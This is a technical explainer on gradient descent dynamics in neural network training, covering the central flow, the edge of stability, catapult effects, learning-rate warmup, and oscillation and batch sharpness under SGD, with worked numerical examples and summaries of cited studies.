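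L(x, s, v) = ½(s + v)x² − gs

On the floor, where x is zero, v has no effect on the loss, so gradient flow never changes v. Once s + v reaches 2/η, the central flow raises s by ηg/2 per step and lowers v by the same amount. With η = 0.1 and g = 2, that amount is 0.1, and the sharpness stays at 20. The loss on the floor keeps falling by 0.2 per step, half as fast as under gradient flow.

In general, the loss along the central flow changes at the rate −η(‖∇L‖² − α²/β). The difference in parentheses can't be negative, because α²/β is the squared length of a projection of ∇L, and a projection is never longer than the original vector. The loss on the average path therefore never rises, and it falls no faster than it would under gradient flow from the same point.

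Raising the learning rate from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the speed along this path. It also lowers the limit on sharpness from 200 to 100, which confines the run to a smaller part of the landscape.

### How well it predicts real runs

Cohen and colleagues tested the central flow on a vision transformer trained with squared error on part of CIFAR-10 at η = 0.01. The sharpness reached the threshold of 200 around step 2,900. After that, the weights of gradient descent moved far from those of gradient flow but stayed close to those of the central flow. For a short time the central flow was a worse match than gradient flow, because it applies its penalty immediately, while gradient descent has to build up an oscillation first. The predicted σ² matched the measured variance of the oscillation.

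A second direction became unstable around step 3,600, and a third did later. With several unstable directions, a table of variances and covariances replaces σ². Cohen and colleagues required that no curvature rise above 2/η and that the weights oscillate only in directions whose curvature has reached 2/η. Only one table meets both requirements. It correctly predicted how strongly the weights oscillated in each of the three directions, although the individual swings looked erratic.

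The loss along the central flow fell steadily, while the measured training loss was higher and uneven because the weights were oscillating. An offset x on a parabola of curvature 2/η adds x²/η to the loss, so the training loss should exceed the loss along the central flow by σ²/η on average, where σ² is the variance of the oscillation. If several directions oscillate, the excess should be the sum of their variances divided by η. The measured curve agreed with this. In these runs, the training loss rose because the oscillations grew, while the loss along the central flow kept falling.

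They found similar agreement in five other kinds of network, including a small transformer and two other sequence models that learned a sorting task. The limits they report are considerable, however:

- The derivation is informal, and experiments are its main support.
- It covers only full-batch training.
- Computing the flow is expensive, so all the networks and datasets were small. They expect it to hold for larger ones, since the edge of stability looks much the same there, but could not check.
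- It loses accuracy as the learning rate grows. At very large learning rates a real run sometimes diverges in mid-training, which the central flow never does.
- It is less accurate with cross-entropy than with squared error, after very large spikes, and in networks with non-smooth parts such as ReLU, a common function that sets negative inputs to zero.

Berthier narrowed some of these gaps by identifying a setting in which the central flow should be the exact limit of gradient descent. The loss is a steep valley with a gentle slope along its floor, and ε measures the steepness of the floor relative to the walls. The weights cross the valley at every step, the sharpness cycles over about 1/√ε steps, and the run moves along the floor over about 1/ε steps. For ε = 0.0001, these timescales are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. As ε shrinks, the three processes separate and averaging over the faster ones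 becomes accurate. Berthier describes the result as a well-supported conjecture because the method doesn't bound the error. The method also assumes that the limiting path stays at or below the threshold, and one can construct losses where this fails.

Newer models keep more of the detail. The central flow holds the sharpness at exactly 2/η, whereas *Edge Flow* gives the size of the oscillation its own equation and so reproduces the overshoot. *Rod Flow* follows the midpoint of two successive positions and the distance between them. Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived the rod flow and the central flow from one function of two points, which Litman had introduced:

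L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

This function is stationary exactly where gradient descent stays at one point or alternates between two. Regis and Chewi found that the rod flow averages only over the crossings of the valley, while the central flow also averages over the cycles in sharpness. They also derived central flows for momentum and Adam, which the 2024 work did not cover. So these models are compatible descriptions of the same process at different levels of detail.

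### Is the average path a local search?

Gradient descent at the edge of stability departs from gradient flow and doesn't lower the loss at every step, but its average path is much closer to the traditional picture. This path is smooth, the loss along it never rises, and its direction at each point depends only on derivatives of the loss at that point. These now include third derivatives, which enter through the gradient of the sharpness.

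The central flow therefore cannot cross a barrier higher than its current loss. Real runs stay close to the central flow, which is indirect evidence that they stay in one valley too. If gradient descent had jumped into a different valley, it would probably have moved further from the central flow.

Oscillation adds a push that small steps lack, because the gradient on the walls has a component that may be absent on the floor. In the example above, this component moves the weight v steadily although the floor has no slope in that direction. Moving v alone along the floor would not lower the loss, but moving s and v together does, so the requirement that each change lower the loss holds only for the movement as a whole. The extra push always points towards lower sharpness and is only strong enough to cancel progressive sharpening, so it cannot pull the weights towards some distant good solution.

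When several directions are unstable, their oscillations influence one another, and Cohen et al. and Damian et al. both describe the resulting motion as chaotic. Small differences between two runs can grow into quite different sequences of swings. This matters little where the average paths agree, as they did in the vision transformer. It could matter more where a valley forks, because the exact position of the weights might determine which branch the run takes. The central flow predicts how far the weights swing but not where they are at a given step.

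It also applies only to runs that start below the threshold. *Rod Flow* gives a two-weight example where the nearest minimum is too sharp from the beginning. Gradient flow converges to that minimum anyway, but gradient descent bounces across the valley until the sharpness has fallen to 2/η and ends up somewhere else.

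## The catapult: large steps at the start of training

Most of the runs described so far began with a sharpness below the stability threshold and reached it later, but a run can also begin above it. On a quadratic, the loss would then grow until training broke down. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues found in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning* (2020) that real networks often recover. The loss rises sharply during the first few steps, the curvature falls, and training then converges to a flatter solution than it would have reached with small steps. They called this the catapult effect. The loss spikes at the edge of stability are smaller versions of it, which recur because progressive sharpening keeps raising the sharpness again.

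### A network small enough to solve

Lewkowycz and colleagues worked out the effect in a network with one input, one hidden layer of n units, one output and no nonlinear functions. Its weights form two lists of n numbers, u and v. There is a single training example with input 1 and target 0, so the output is f = u·v/√n and the loss is ½f². A step of gradient descent changes the weights like this:

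u → u − (ηf/√n)v

v → v − (ηf/√n)u

If we multiply out the new value of u·v, the individual weights enter only through f and one other quantity, λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n. Doing the same for λ gives two equations that describe the whole run:

f → (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n)f

λ → λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

Nothing here is an approximation. λ is the squared length of the output's gradient. It equals the sharpness wherever the loss is zero, so it serves as the measure of curvature. In larger networks, its counterpart is the largest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, a matrix that describes how much changing the weights to alter the output on one example also alters the output on the others.

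Apart from the term η²f²/n, the first equation is the gradient descent rule for a parabola with curvature λ. In a wide network, that term and the change in λ are both tiny at first because they are divided by n. The behavior after that depends on the initial value of ηλ.

- Below 2, the output shrinks to zero before λ has time to change much.
- Between 2 and 4, the output changes sign and grows at every step while λ barely moves. Once f² is comparable to n, λ starts to fall quickly. It keeps falling until ηλ is below 2, and then the output shrinks to zero. This is the catapult.
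- Above 4, the factor ηλ − 4 is positive, so λ grows along with the output and the run diverges.

The output has to grow from ordinary size to about √n. The number of steps this takes is proportional to log n, so even a very wide network does this quickly. In an infinitely wide network, λ would never change, and the loss would diverge whenever ηλ exceeded 2.

The catapult needs the second layer because, with squared error, a single-layer linear model has the same curvature everywhere and so has no flatter region to move to. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase*, found the same contrast for logistic loss, the two-category form of cross-entropy. Their proof covers an artificial dataset in which two identical inputs carry opposite labels. Too large a learning rate left the one-layer model's loss stuck above its minimum, while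 the two-layer model had a range of learning rates at which the loss first rose and then converged. The division into three cases doesn't carry over to data that a linear model can classify perfectly, because the loss there has no minimum at finite weights.

### The catapult in numbers

In a run with n = 100, η = 1 and an initial f = 1, λ starts at 3, well above the stability threshold of 2.

| Step | f | λ | Loss ½f² | Multiplier 1 − ηλ + η²f²/n |
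|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.50 | −1.99 |
| 1 | −1.99 | 2.99 | 1.98 | −1.95 |
| 2 | 3.88 | 2.95 | 7.53 | −1.80 |
| 3 | −6.98 | 2.79 | 24.39 | −1.30 |
| 4 | 9.11 | 2.20 | 41.47 | −0.37 |
| 5 | −3.40 | 0.71 | 5.77 | 0.40 |
| 6 | −1.37 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 7 | −0.94 | 0.26 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 10 | −0.43 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The output nearly doubles in size at each of the first three steps, while λ falls by only 7%. At step 4 the loss is 83 times its initial value. λ is still above 2, so on a parabola the output would keep growing. But η²f²/n has risen from 0.01 to 0.83, which brings the multiplier to −0.37. The same step cuts λ from 2.20 to 0.71. From then on the output approaches zero from one side, as it would with small steps, and λ settles at about 0.18.

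Gradient flow keeps λ² − 4f²/n constant in this model, so from the same start it would reach zero loss at λ = √(9 − 0.04), or about 2.99. The catapult ends at a solution with roughly a seventeenth of that curvature. At η = 0.5, where ηλ starts at 1.5, gradient descent ends at λ = 2.98, almost the same as gradient flow. At η = 1.4, where ηλ starts at 4.2, λ rises from the first step and the run eventually diverges.

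### Tests on real networks

Lewkowycz and colleagues used the model's boundaries to predict how ordinary networks would behave. They measured λ₀, the largest eigenvalue of the kernel at the start of training, and trained copies of each network from the same initial weights at many learning rates. One network had three hidden layers of 2,048 ReLU units and learned to recognize handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its predicted critical rate, 2/λ₀, was 6.25. Another was a wide residual network, a standard image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Its predicted critical rate was 0.18. Both networks trained on minibatches without momentum.

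The model predicted the lower boundary well. Below 2/λ₀, the curvature stayed roughly constant early in training. Between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, the loss rose and came back down within ten steps, and the curvature dropped below 2/η, although in the residual network the curvature rose first. The model's upper boundary of 4/λ₀ was too low for networks with ReLU units, which kept training up to about 12/λ₀. Lewkowycz and colleagues conjecture that this is the usual limit for such networks. With tanh units, the limit was closer to 4/λ₀. They could not explain the wider range with ReLU, but suggested that these units might reduce curvature in a separate way.

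All these experiments used squared error and fairly wide networks. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) analysed the same two-layer model with the usual scaling of initial weights, and found that its largest stable learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The paper concludes that catapults alone can't explain why wide networks tolerate such large learning rates.

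Accuracy on new data was usually best above the critical rate. A one-layer ReLU network trained on 512 digits with full-batch gradient descent did best at a learning rate close to 12/λ₀. So did a convolutional network and a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 when every run had the same number of steps. That comparison favours large learning rates, since a run with small steps may not have got far. Lewkowycz and colleagues therefore repeated it with equal amounts of gradient-flow time, and lowered the rate to the same final value at the end of each run. The residual network still did best above the critical rate. The convolutional network did equally well at all rates up to the maximum, and its accuracy didn't correlate with curvature. So the flatter solutions that a catapult reliably leads to aren't always more accurate on new data.

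### Whether anything was crossed

The worked example has only one valley, so the run did not cross a barrier into another when the loss rose 83-fold. The loss is zero whenever u and v are perpendicular, and all such pairs form one connected set. Starting from any of them, we can shrink both lists towards zero while keeping them perpendicular, so the loss stays at zero and the curvature falls as low as we like.

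The run is easier to follow through the sum u + v and the difference u − v. Each step multiplies the sum by 1 − ηf/√n and the difference by 1 + ηf/√n. In the example |f| never reaches √n = 10, so both factors stay positive and the sum and difference change only in length. Call their lengths a and b. The output is (a² − b²)/(4√n), so the loss is zero along the line a = b, the floor of a valley that gets flatter towards the origin. The run starts at about (a, b) = (17.9, 16.7). Gradient flow slides to the floor at about (17.3, 17.3) and stops. Gradient descent at η = 1 bounces back and forth across the floor and comes to rest at about (4.2, 4.2).

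The loss is zero along the straight line between these two solutions, and it falls steadily along the straight line from the starting point to the flat solution. So a chain of tiny improvements leading to the flat solution existed, but gradient flow took the steepest way down, which led to a nearer solution where the slope vanished. Carlsmith's argument requires such a chain for small steps to reach a distant solution, but in this model having one isn't enough.

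For real networks the evidence is less direct. Lewkowycz and colleagues did not measure the loss between the solutions that small and large learning rates reached. They did replace the one-layer digit classifier with its linear approximation after ten steps, when the catapult was over. For learning rates up to about 4/λ₀, further training brought the approximation to the same accuracy as the network. With squared error, a linear model's loss landscape has only one valley, so the network probably stayed in one valley for the rest of training. This doesn't tell us whether it had left a different valley during the first ten steps.

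In *Catapults in SGD* (2023), Zhu, Liu and colleagues trained a five-layer network on 128 CIFAR-10 images with full-batch gradient descent at a learning rate of 6, above the critical rate of 3.6. They split the loss into the part along the kernel's five leading directions and the part along all the others. Only the first part spiked, while the second fell almost without interruption. The network had kept what it had learned in those other directions, which is why the total loss returned to its earlier level so quickly. This fits a run swinging between the walls of one valley, though it doesn't exclude a move into a neighbouring valley.

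### Catapults during stochastic training

With minibatches, the critical learning rate varies from step to step because the loss on each batch has its own curvature. A learning rate that is safe for most batches can be too large for a few. Zhu and colleagues tested whether this explains the spikes in SGD's training loss. They trained three small networks and checked every step at which the loss on the whole training set rose. In 95% to 97% of these cases, the learning rate was above the critical rate of the batch just used. When they chose a learning rate below the critical rate of every batch, a shallow network trained without spikes.

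The spikes also had the other marks of catapults. The kernel's largest eigenvalue dropped at each one and mostly rose or stayed level in between, and the spike lay almost entirely along the kernel's leading direction. The same pattern appeared in a wide residual network and a vision transformer, both trained on a subset of CIFAR-10. (The causes of loss spikes in large language-model runs are a separate matter, taken up with the measurements on those models.)

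In *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Gess and Heydecker (2026) proved that SGD and full-batch descent catapult under different conditions. They studied the two-layer model with several training examples, all with target 0, and a batch size of one. An example with input s multiplies the output by about 1 − ηλs² while the output is small. These multipliers compound over many steps, so the output grows if the average of log|1 − ηλs²| is positive. Full-batch descent averages s² first and then applies a single multiplier.

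In one of their examples, ηλ = 0.4 and each input is 1 with probability 0.6 or 3 with probability 0.4. The average of s² is 4.2, so the full-batch multiplier is 1 − 0.4 × 4.2 = −0.68 and the output shrinks. Under SGD the multipliers are 0.6 and −2.6. The average logarithm of their sizes is 0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 2.6, or about 0.076, which means growth of about 8% per step. So SGD is certain to produce a large spike eventually, even though full-batch descent converges without one at the same learning rate. In another example, full-batch descent catapults while SGD typically shrinks the output.

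Even where spikes are not typical, a run of unlucky draws can cause one. The probability of this falls only as a power of the network's width, and for one dataset it is still about a quarter at a width of 10¹². The probability of a substantial drop in curvature without a large spike falls exponentially with width, so such drops are far less likely. In this model, SGD therefore escapes sharp regions almost exclusively through catapults.

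Do catapults change what a network learns, as well as how flat its solution is? Zhu and colleagues measured which changes to the input affect the network's output most, and compared the result with the same measurement on the true function. The closer the match, the better the network has picked out the features that matter. On one synthetic task, smaller batches gave more catapults, a closer match and a lower test loss:

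| Batch size | Test loss | Match with the true features (1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 (full batch) | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Smaller batches also make the gradient noisier, so catapults may not explain the whole effect. Two further experiments suggest that they contribute. In the first, batch size made little difference at a learning rate 20 times smaller, which was too low for catapults. However, a smaller learning rate also weakens the effect of the noise. The second experiment is better evidence because it used full-batch training, which has no minibatch noise. Zhu and colleagues triggered several catapults in a row by raising the learning rate each time the previous one had subsided, and both the match and the test performance improved with the number of catapults. Because the learning rate rose along with the number of catapults,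 it is not certain which of them mattered.

The benefit also depends on the task. Catapults helped when the true function depended on a few directions in the input, but much less when it varied in every direction. They seem to shift the network towards solutions that rely on fewer features, which is useful only if the task itself depends on few features.

### Warmup as a gradual catapult

The full-batch runs with several catapults ended at learning rates that would have made training diverge if used from the start. Each catapult lowered the curvature, which allowed the next increase in the learning rate. Practitioners do something similar when they warm up the learning rate, raising it from zero or near zero to a target value over the first part of training. Warmup is standard for large language models.

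Kalra and Barkeshli (2024), in *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?*, explained learning rate warmup with the feedback loop from self-stabilization, in which a growing oscillation pushes the sharpness down. In their account, the learning rate η rises over time, which lowers the stability threshold 2/η, while the sharpness can drift up or down by itself.

If the sharpness is rising, it meets the falling threshold, and the run then goes through a continuous series of small catapults that force the sharpness down along the threshold until warmup ends. If the sharpness is already falling, the threshold reaches it only by falling faster. This happens with a fast warmup and causes one or more separate catapults. With a slow warmup, the threshold may never reach the sharpness, and the learning rate then rises to its target without any instability. Whether the sharpness is rising or falling, a longer warmup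 makes the catapults milder. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (2023) reports that with momentum, warmup can instead set off particularly large catapults.

Kalra and Barkeshli varied the target learning rate and the length of warmup independently, for wide residual networks on image datasets and for transformers on Wikipedia text. Longer warmups let networks train at higher target rates. At a fixed target rate, the length of warmup had little effect on final performance, except near the point where training fails. They concluded that warmup helps mainly by allowing larger learning rates. Networks initialized in a flat region gained little from warmup, except that a wider range of target rates worked.

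If warmup works by bringing the learning rate up to the threshold, the steps before it gets there are mostly wasted. Kalra and Barkeshli estimated this critical rate at the start of training by trying steps of different lengths, which took about ten extra evaluations of the loss, and began warmup from there. This eliminated up to half of the warmup steps, and nearly all of them when the target learning rate was below the critical rate. The method sometimes failed for transformers trained with SGD, because the loss did not spike at the start.

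Warmup matters more for Adam, a widely used optimizer that scales each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. Its stability depends on the preconditioned sharpness, which is the sharpness after this rescaling. This sharpness starts very high even in networks that begin in a flat region, because some weights have gradients close to zero at first and Adam magnifies their steps. Adam also recovers badly from a large catapult, because the spike in the gradients stays in its running averages long afterwards and keeps the steps too small. Kalra and Barkeshli changed how Adam sets its initial averages, which lowered the preconditioned sharpness at the start and gave much of the benefit of warmup, though their networks were small. In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026), warmups of 1% to 5% of training left the loss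 curves noisy, while a 10% warmup made them noticeably smoother.

Curvature can fall early in training without catapults. Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi (2025), in *Why Do We Need Warm-up?*, trained language models of 70 to 410 million weights with SGD at a very small constant learning rate, and the curvature fell roughly in proportion to the loss for much of early training. When they trained the smallest model at larger rates, progressive sharpening took over at about the same loss whatever the learning rate, after about 20% of the total reduction in loss. Under gradient flow, the sharpness in the earlier example with two weights and a target of 10 also falls before it rises. In such cases the learning rate can rise as the curvature falls, and Alimisis and colleagues proved that this schedule converges faster than a fixed rate for losses whose curvature falls in this way.

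The measurements by Alimisis and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Kalra and Barkeshli, who found that standard transformers start in flat regions where sharpness tends to rise. Alimisis and colleagues compared gradients from successive minibatches instead of computing the Hessian. This is a noisier measure of curvature, and they found that its initial value depended on how the weights were scaled.

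Warmup may help even when the curvature doesn't change. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (Topollai and Choromanska, 2026) analyses warmup on a fixed quadratic. Suppose that at the target rate ηh is 1.9 in some direction of curvature h. The multiplier is then −0.9, and each step removes only 19% of the loss in that direction. During warmup ηh passes through every value from 0 to 1.9, including those near 1, where a single step removes almost all of that loss. Averaged over the warmup, a step removes about 88%. But directions of low curvature make only about half as much progress during warmup as they would at the full rate. The best length of warmup depends on this trade-off, and at high target rates it grows with the length of training.

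In Topollai and Choromanska's experiments on language models of 60 to 350 million weights, the best runs spent between 23% and 39% of training on warmup, far more than they needed to avoid divergence. Some runs with long warmups were behind at first and overtook those with shorter ones only after both warmups had ended. This appears to conflict with the finding that warmup length hardly matters once the target learning rate is fixed. The two results may be compatible, because long warmups helped mainly at high target rates, which Kalra and Barkeshli would place near the point of failure. Topollai and Choromanska accept that changing curvature can also contribute to the benefit of warmup. Their quadratic shows only that this benefit is not, by itself, evidence of a catapult.

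## Oscillation between valley walls in stochastic training

Distinguishing a jump over a barrier from a swing between the walls of one valley requires measuring the loss between successive weights. The loss has a hump there if the step crossed a barrier, and a dip if it swung between walls. Xing, Arpit and colleagues (2018) measured this in *A Walk with SGD* for image classifiers, including ones trained on minibatches.

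### The loss between successive weights

They trained two standard networks, VGG-11 and ResNet-56, and a small fully connected one. After each update, they took ten evenly spaced points on the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. At each point they computed the loss on the whole training set, even when the update came from a minibatch.

With full-batch gradient descent on VGG-11, from about the fifteenth step, the loss dipped along the line between each pair of successive weights, and successive gradients pointed in almost opposite directions. Both results would occur if the weights landed on alternate walls of a valley. Xing and colleagues took the lowest loss on each line as the height of the valley floor, and this height fell almost without interruption.

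With batches of 100 images, the dip was still there, but successive gradients were less directly opposed. After 40 steps the network had moved about 1.7 units from its starting weights, compared with 1.4 under full-batch descent. So SGD seems to travel along the valley while it bounces between the walls.

They also counted barriers over whole epochs, each a 450-step pass through the training data. A step counts as crossing a barrier if the loss at some point along it is higher than at both ends.

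| Barriers crossed during | VGG-11 | ResNet-56 | Fully connected network |
|---|---|---|---|
| the first epoch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the tenth | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| the 25th | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| the 100th | 13 | 23 | (trained for 40 epochs) |

Even the highest count is only 5% of the steps in its epoch, even though the rule counts humps of any size. The full-batch experiments lacked such direct evidence for staying in one valley. However, this evidence covers only single steps. A run could climb a ridge over several steps and descend on the far side without a hump inside any one of them.

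A larger learning rate made the weights bounce much higher. In the first epoch on VGG-11, the loss at the ends of a step averaged 0.0625 above the lowest loss between them at a learning rate of 0.1, and 0.0102 above it at 0.05. By epoch 25, these averages had fallen to 0.0104 and 0.0035.

The lowest points of successive lines rose and fell under SGD. Xing and colleagues interpreted the rises as barriers on the valley floor and concluded that a large learning rate helps because the weights pass above them. The May 2018 version of the paper keeps this claim, but the evidence for it is weak.

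The apparent floor, meaning the lowest loss on the line between successive weights, can rise without a barrier. A round bowl with loss ½(x² + z²) has no barriers, but noisy steps could move the weights from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) and then to (1, 1). The first line passes through the bottom, where the loss is 0. The second line misses the bottom, and its lowest loss is 0.1. The apparent floor rises only because the second line cuts the bowl in a different place. When noise acts in many steep directions, most lines will miss the bottom, and by varying amounts.

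Being high on the valley walls would not by itself carry the weights over a real bump in the floor either. In a valley with loss c(y) + ½ax², y is the position along the floor, c(y) is the height of the floor there, and x is the distance from the floor. The slope along y is the same at every x, so a bump in c pushes back just as hard on weights high up the walls as on weights at the bottom. Training can get past the bump only if it fades higher up the walls or is short enough to cross in one step.

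One result from Xing and colleagues counts against their own claim. SGD with a small learning rate stays close to the valley floor, so if barriers lay across the floor, it should run into them and probably cross some. In their experiments it didn't. They suggest that the loss probably keeps falling in other directions, so training can continue without crossing a barrier. If so, small steps could get past the barriers too.

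### What replaces the 2/η rule

In any valley with convex walls, the loss between two points of equal height is lower than at either point. The loss therefore dips between successive weights whether too much curvature makes them jump across the valley or minibatch noise scatters them around the floor, so the dip doesn't explain why the weights are on the walls.

Under SGD, the full-batch sharpness usually levels off below 2/η, and lower for smaller batches, so it can't establish whether SGD oscillates between valley walls. Cohen and colleagues still found signs of some kind of edge of stability. SGD updates sometimes raised and sometimes lowered the training loss in expectation, while updates with a smaller step or a larger batch would consistently have lowered it.

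Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, distinguished the two kinds of oscillation by changing the learning rate or batch size mid-run. A higher learning rate or smaller batch makes a noise-driven oscillation somewhat wider, and it then settles again. The same change sets off a catapult if curvature drives the oscillation.

They also showed that a quantity can sit at 2/η without any instability. Write g for the gradient on a random batch and H for the full-batch Hessian. To second order, a step changes the full-batch loss on average by

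−η‖∇L‖² + ½η² × average of gᵀHg

If the loss has levelled off, these two terms cancel, and the ratio of the average gᵀHg to ‖∇L‖² equals 2/η. This happens however flat the valley is, so a ratio of 2/η shows only that the weights are oscillating.

The quantity that does mark the edge uses the Hessian of each batch's own loss, H_B. Andreyev and Beneventano call it batch sharpness:

average of gᵀH_Bg / average of ‖g‖²

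Batch sharpness measures the curvature of a batch's loss in the direction of that batch's gradient. By the same second-order calculation, a step on average lowers the loss on the batch used to compute it if batch sharpness is below 2/η and raises that loss if it is above.

A model with a single weight x and two training examples shows how batch sharpness differs from ordinary sharpness. Let the losses on the two examples be ½x² and ½ × 9x². Their curvatures are 1 and 9, so the full-batch sharpness is 5. With a batch size of one, the gradients are x and 9x, and batch sharpness is (1 × 1 + 81 × 9)/(1 + 81), or about 8.9. It exceeds 5 because the example with more curvature also has the larger gradient, so it counts for more. At η = 0.3, the threshold 2/η is about 6.7, between the two measures. Full-batch descent multiplies x by −0.5 at each step and converges. SGD multiplies it by 0.7 or −1.7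 with equal probability, so the magnitude of x typically grows by about 9% per step.

Andreyev and Beneventano trained fully connected, convolutional and residual networks on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Across different batch sizes and learning rates, batch sharpness rose to 2/η and then hovered there. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time, at a lower level.

The mid-run changes are stronger evidence than the plateau. Once batch sharpness had reached 2/η, raising the learning rate or reducing the batch size made the loss spike, and batch sharpness then settled at the threshold again. Full-batch sharpness was below 2/η before and after the change, so a rule based on it would predict no spike. Earlier in training, the same kind of change caused no spike, although noise was already making the weights oscillate. Lowering the learning rate or increasing the batch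 size let the sharpness rise again.

Catapults also occurred without any change of settings, when several batches in a row happened to have unusually high curvature. This agrees with the finding that most loss spikes in small SGD runs occur when the learning rate is too large for the current batch.

At this edge, where batch sharpness is 2/η, the average step leaves the loss roughly unchanged even on the examples used to compute the step. Steady descent therefore fails even in a weak form that allows for noise, which requires only that each step reduce the loss on its own batch.

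Andreyev and Beneventano proved that, on a quadratic approximation, the gradients grow exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds the threshold by a certain margin. They do not fully explain why training settles there, and they ran experiments only on image classification, mostly at fixed learning rates.

### Why the full-batch sharpness settles lower

Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, explain the lower full-batch sharpness under SGD by adding noise to self-stabilization. As in full-batch training, the sharpness stays level only if the squared oscillation x² averages 2α/β, where α is the strength of progressive sharpening and β the strength of the correction. Instability must produce all of this oscillation when there is no noise, but minibatch noise supplies part of it, so the sharpness settles slightly below the threshold, where the oscillation would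 die out if the noise stopped.

Their formula for the gap below 2/η is

ηβσ²/(4α)

where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise along the direction of greatest curvature. In the earlier loss with two weights, η was 0.1, α was 2 and β was 1. Noise with a variance of 40 in the steep direction would lower the average sharpness there from 20 to about 19.5.

Liao and colleagues trained networks on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images at η = 0.01, where 2/η is 200. The sharpness of their fully connected network settled at about 208 with full batches and 191 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131. Averaging over a batch divides the noise variance by the batch size, so the formula predicts that doubling the batch size halves the gap. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank somewhat faster than that. They mainly tested how the gap varies with batch size because its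 predicted absolute size is sensitive to the measurement of α.

Some evidence does not fit this formula. Andreyev and Beneventano found no consistent power law relating the gap to batch size. Under SGD, the sharpness settles well below 2/η, but it did not when they added Gaussian noise to full-batch gradients. Only noise from randomly reweighting the training examples brought it well below 2/η. The formula includes the variance of the gradient noise but not the differences in curvature between batches, which they consider essential. However, their experiment may not refute the formula, because their Gaussian noise was either equal in all directions or independent for each weight. Minibatch noise tends to concentrate along steep directions, and the formula depends on the noise in those directions.

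Xing and colleagues had already found that noise of equal strength in all directions can hurt training. When they added it to full-batch descent on VGG-11, the weights moved much further than under SGD, but the training loss got stuck. Lowering the learning rate or removing the noise didn't help, but switching to SGD did. So moving the weights a long way at random is not enough to find good solutions.

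The batch size matters even more when the optimizer uses momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues, 2026) reports two plateaus for batch sharpness in small image classifiers. At η = 0.005 and a common momentum setting of 0.9, batch sharpness levels off at about 40 with small batches and 760 with large ones. Without momentum, the threshold would be 400. Momentum therefore confines small-batch training to flatter regions but lets full-batch training enter sharper ones. Much practical training on CIFAR-10 falls between the two plateaus.

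### Most of the movement is oscillation

If most of each step goes back and forth across the valley, removing that part should not slow training. Song, Ahn and Yun (2025) tested this in *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, though they began by hoping to train networks using only that part. Gur-Ari and colleagues had observed in 2018 that the gradient lies almost entirely in a few directions of very high curvature, about as many as there are categories to learn. This suggested that a network might be trained in those directions alone, with less computation.

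Song and colleagues trained a fully connected network on handwritten digits, a convolutional one on CIFAR-10 images and a transformer on a sentiment dataset, each with between 1,000 and 5,000 examples. They ran SGD until the component of the gradient in the top directions (ten for the images, two for sentiment) averaged over 95% of the gradient's length. Then they continued training in three ways:

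- with ordinary SGD;
- with only the part of each update that lay in the top directions;
- with that part removed.

The top directions were recomputed at every step. When each update kept only those directions, the loss stopped falling and even rose slightly, but when they were removed, it fell about as fast as under ordinary SGD. The networks still had plenty to learn when the switch to these modified updates was made, as the convolutional one classified only about 53% of its training images correctly at that point.

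The component of the gradient that reduced the loss was small but not negligible. The two components are perpendicular, so if one has 95% of the gradient's length, the other has about 31%.

Their toy example shows how a gradient can point mostly in a useless direction. Take the loss ½(1000x² + y²) at the point x = 0.01, y = 0.5. The slope is 10 across the valley and 0.5 along it, so the gradient points almost entirely across. But the displacement across the valley contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while the displacement along it contributes 0.125. A little noise in x is enough to keep recreating the steep slope, even though that slope is almost no guide to where the loss can fall in the long run.

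Noise also caused the gradient to lie in the top directions when the networks were trained at small learning rates. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to full-batch descent, the gradient left those directions almost immediately, and it returned as soon as they switched back. Yet the two methods followed nearly the same path through the weights. At the edge of stability, full-batch gradients also lie in the top directions, because curvature drives an oscillation there. Removing the gradient's component in those directions again did not worsen the training loss, and keeping only that component again stopped progress.

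Restricting updates to the top directions also stopped progress with momentum and Adam. Both methods move the weights further along the remaining directions. When Song and colleagues trained the transformer with full-batch descent at a learning rate of 0.01, momentum raised the effective rate to about 0.083 in those directions and lowered it to 0.007 in the top directions.

So the large movements in these runs do little to lower the loss. Most of the learning happens through smaller movements along the valley floor, which look much more like the steady improvement the local-search argument assumes.

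The oscillation still affects where training goes. Song and colleagues found that sharpness rose faster when they removed the top directions and fell when they kept only those, as self-stabilization predicts. Removing the oscillation can therefore lead training to a sharper region without changing its speed, and the network may have learned something different there. The comparison of training losses doesn't test for this difference.

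### Noise and speed in a river valley

If learning happens along the floor, a large learning rate can make faster progress than the loss curve suggests. The valley with loss c(y) + ½ax² is enough to calculate how much faster. Suppose that the gradient in x has a random error with mean zero and variance 1 at each step, and that the gradient in y has none. If v is the average of x², one step turns it into (1 − ηa)²v + η². It stops changing when

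v = η/(a(2 − ηa))

The average excess loss from being up on the valley walls is ½av, which equals η/(2(2 − ηa)). With a = 10, this is 0.05 at η = 0.1 and about 0.0026 at η = 0.01, but y moves ten times as far per step at the larger rate.

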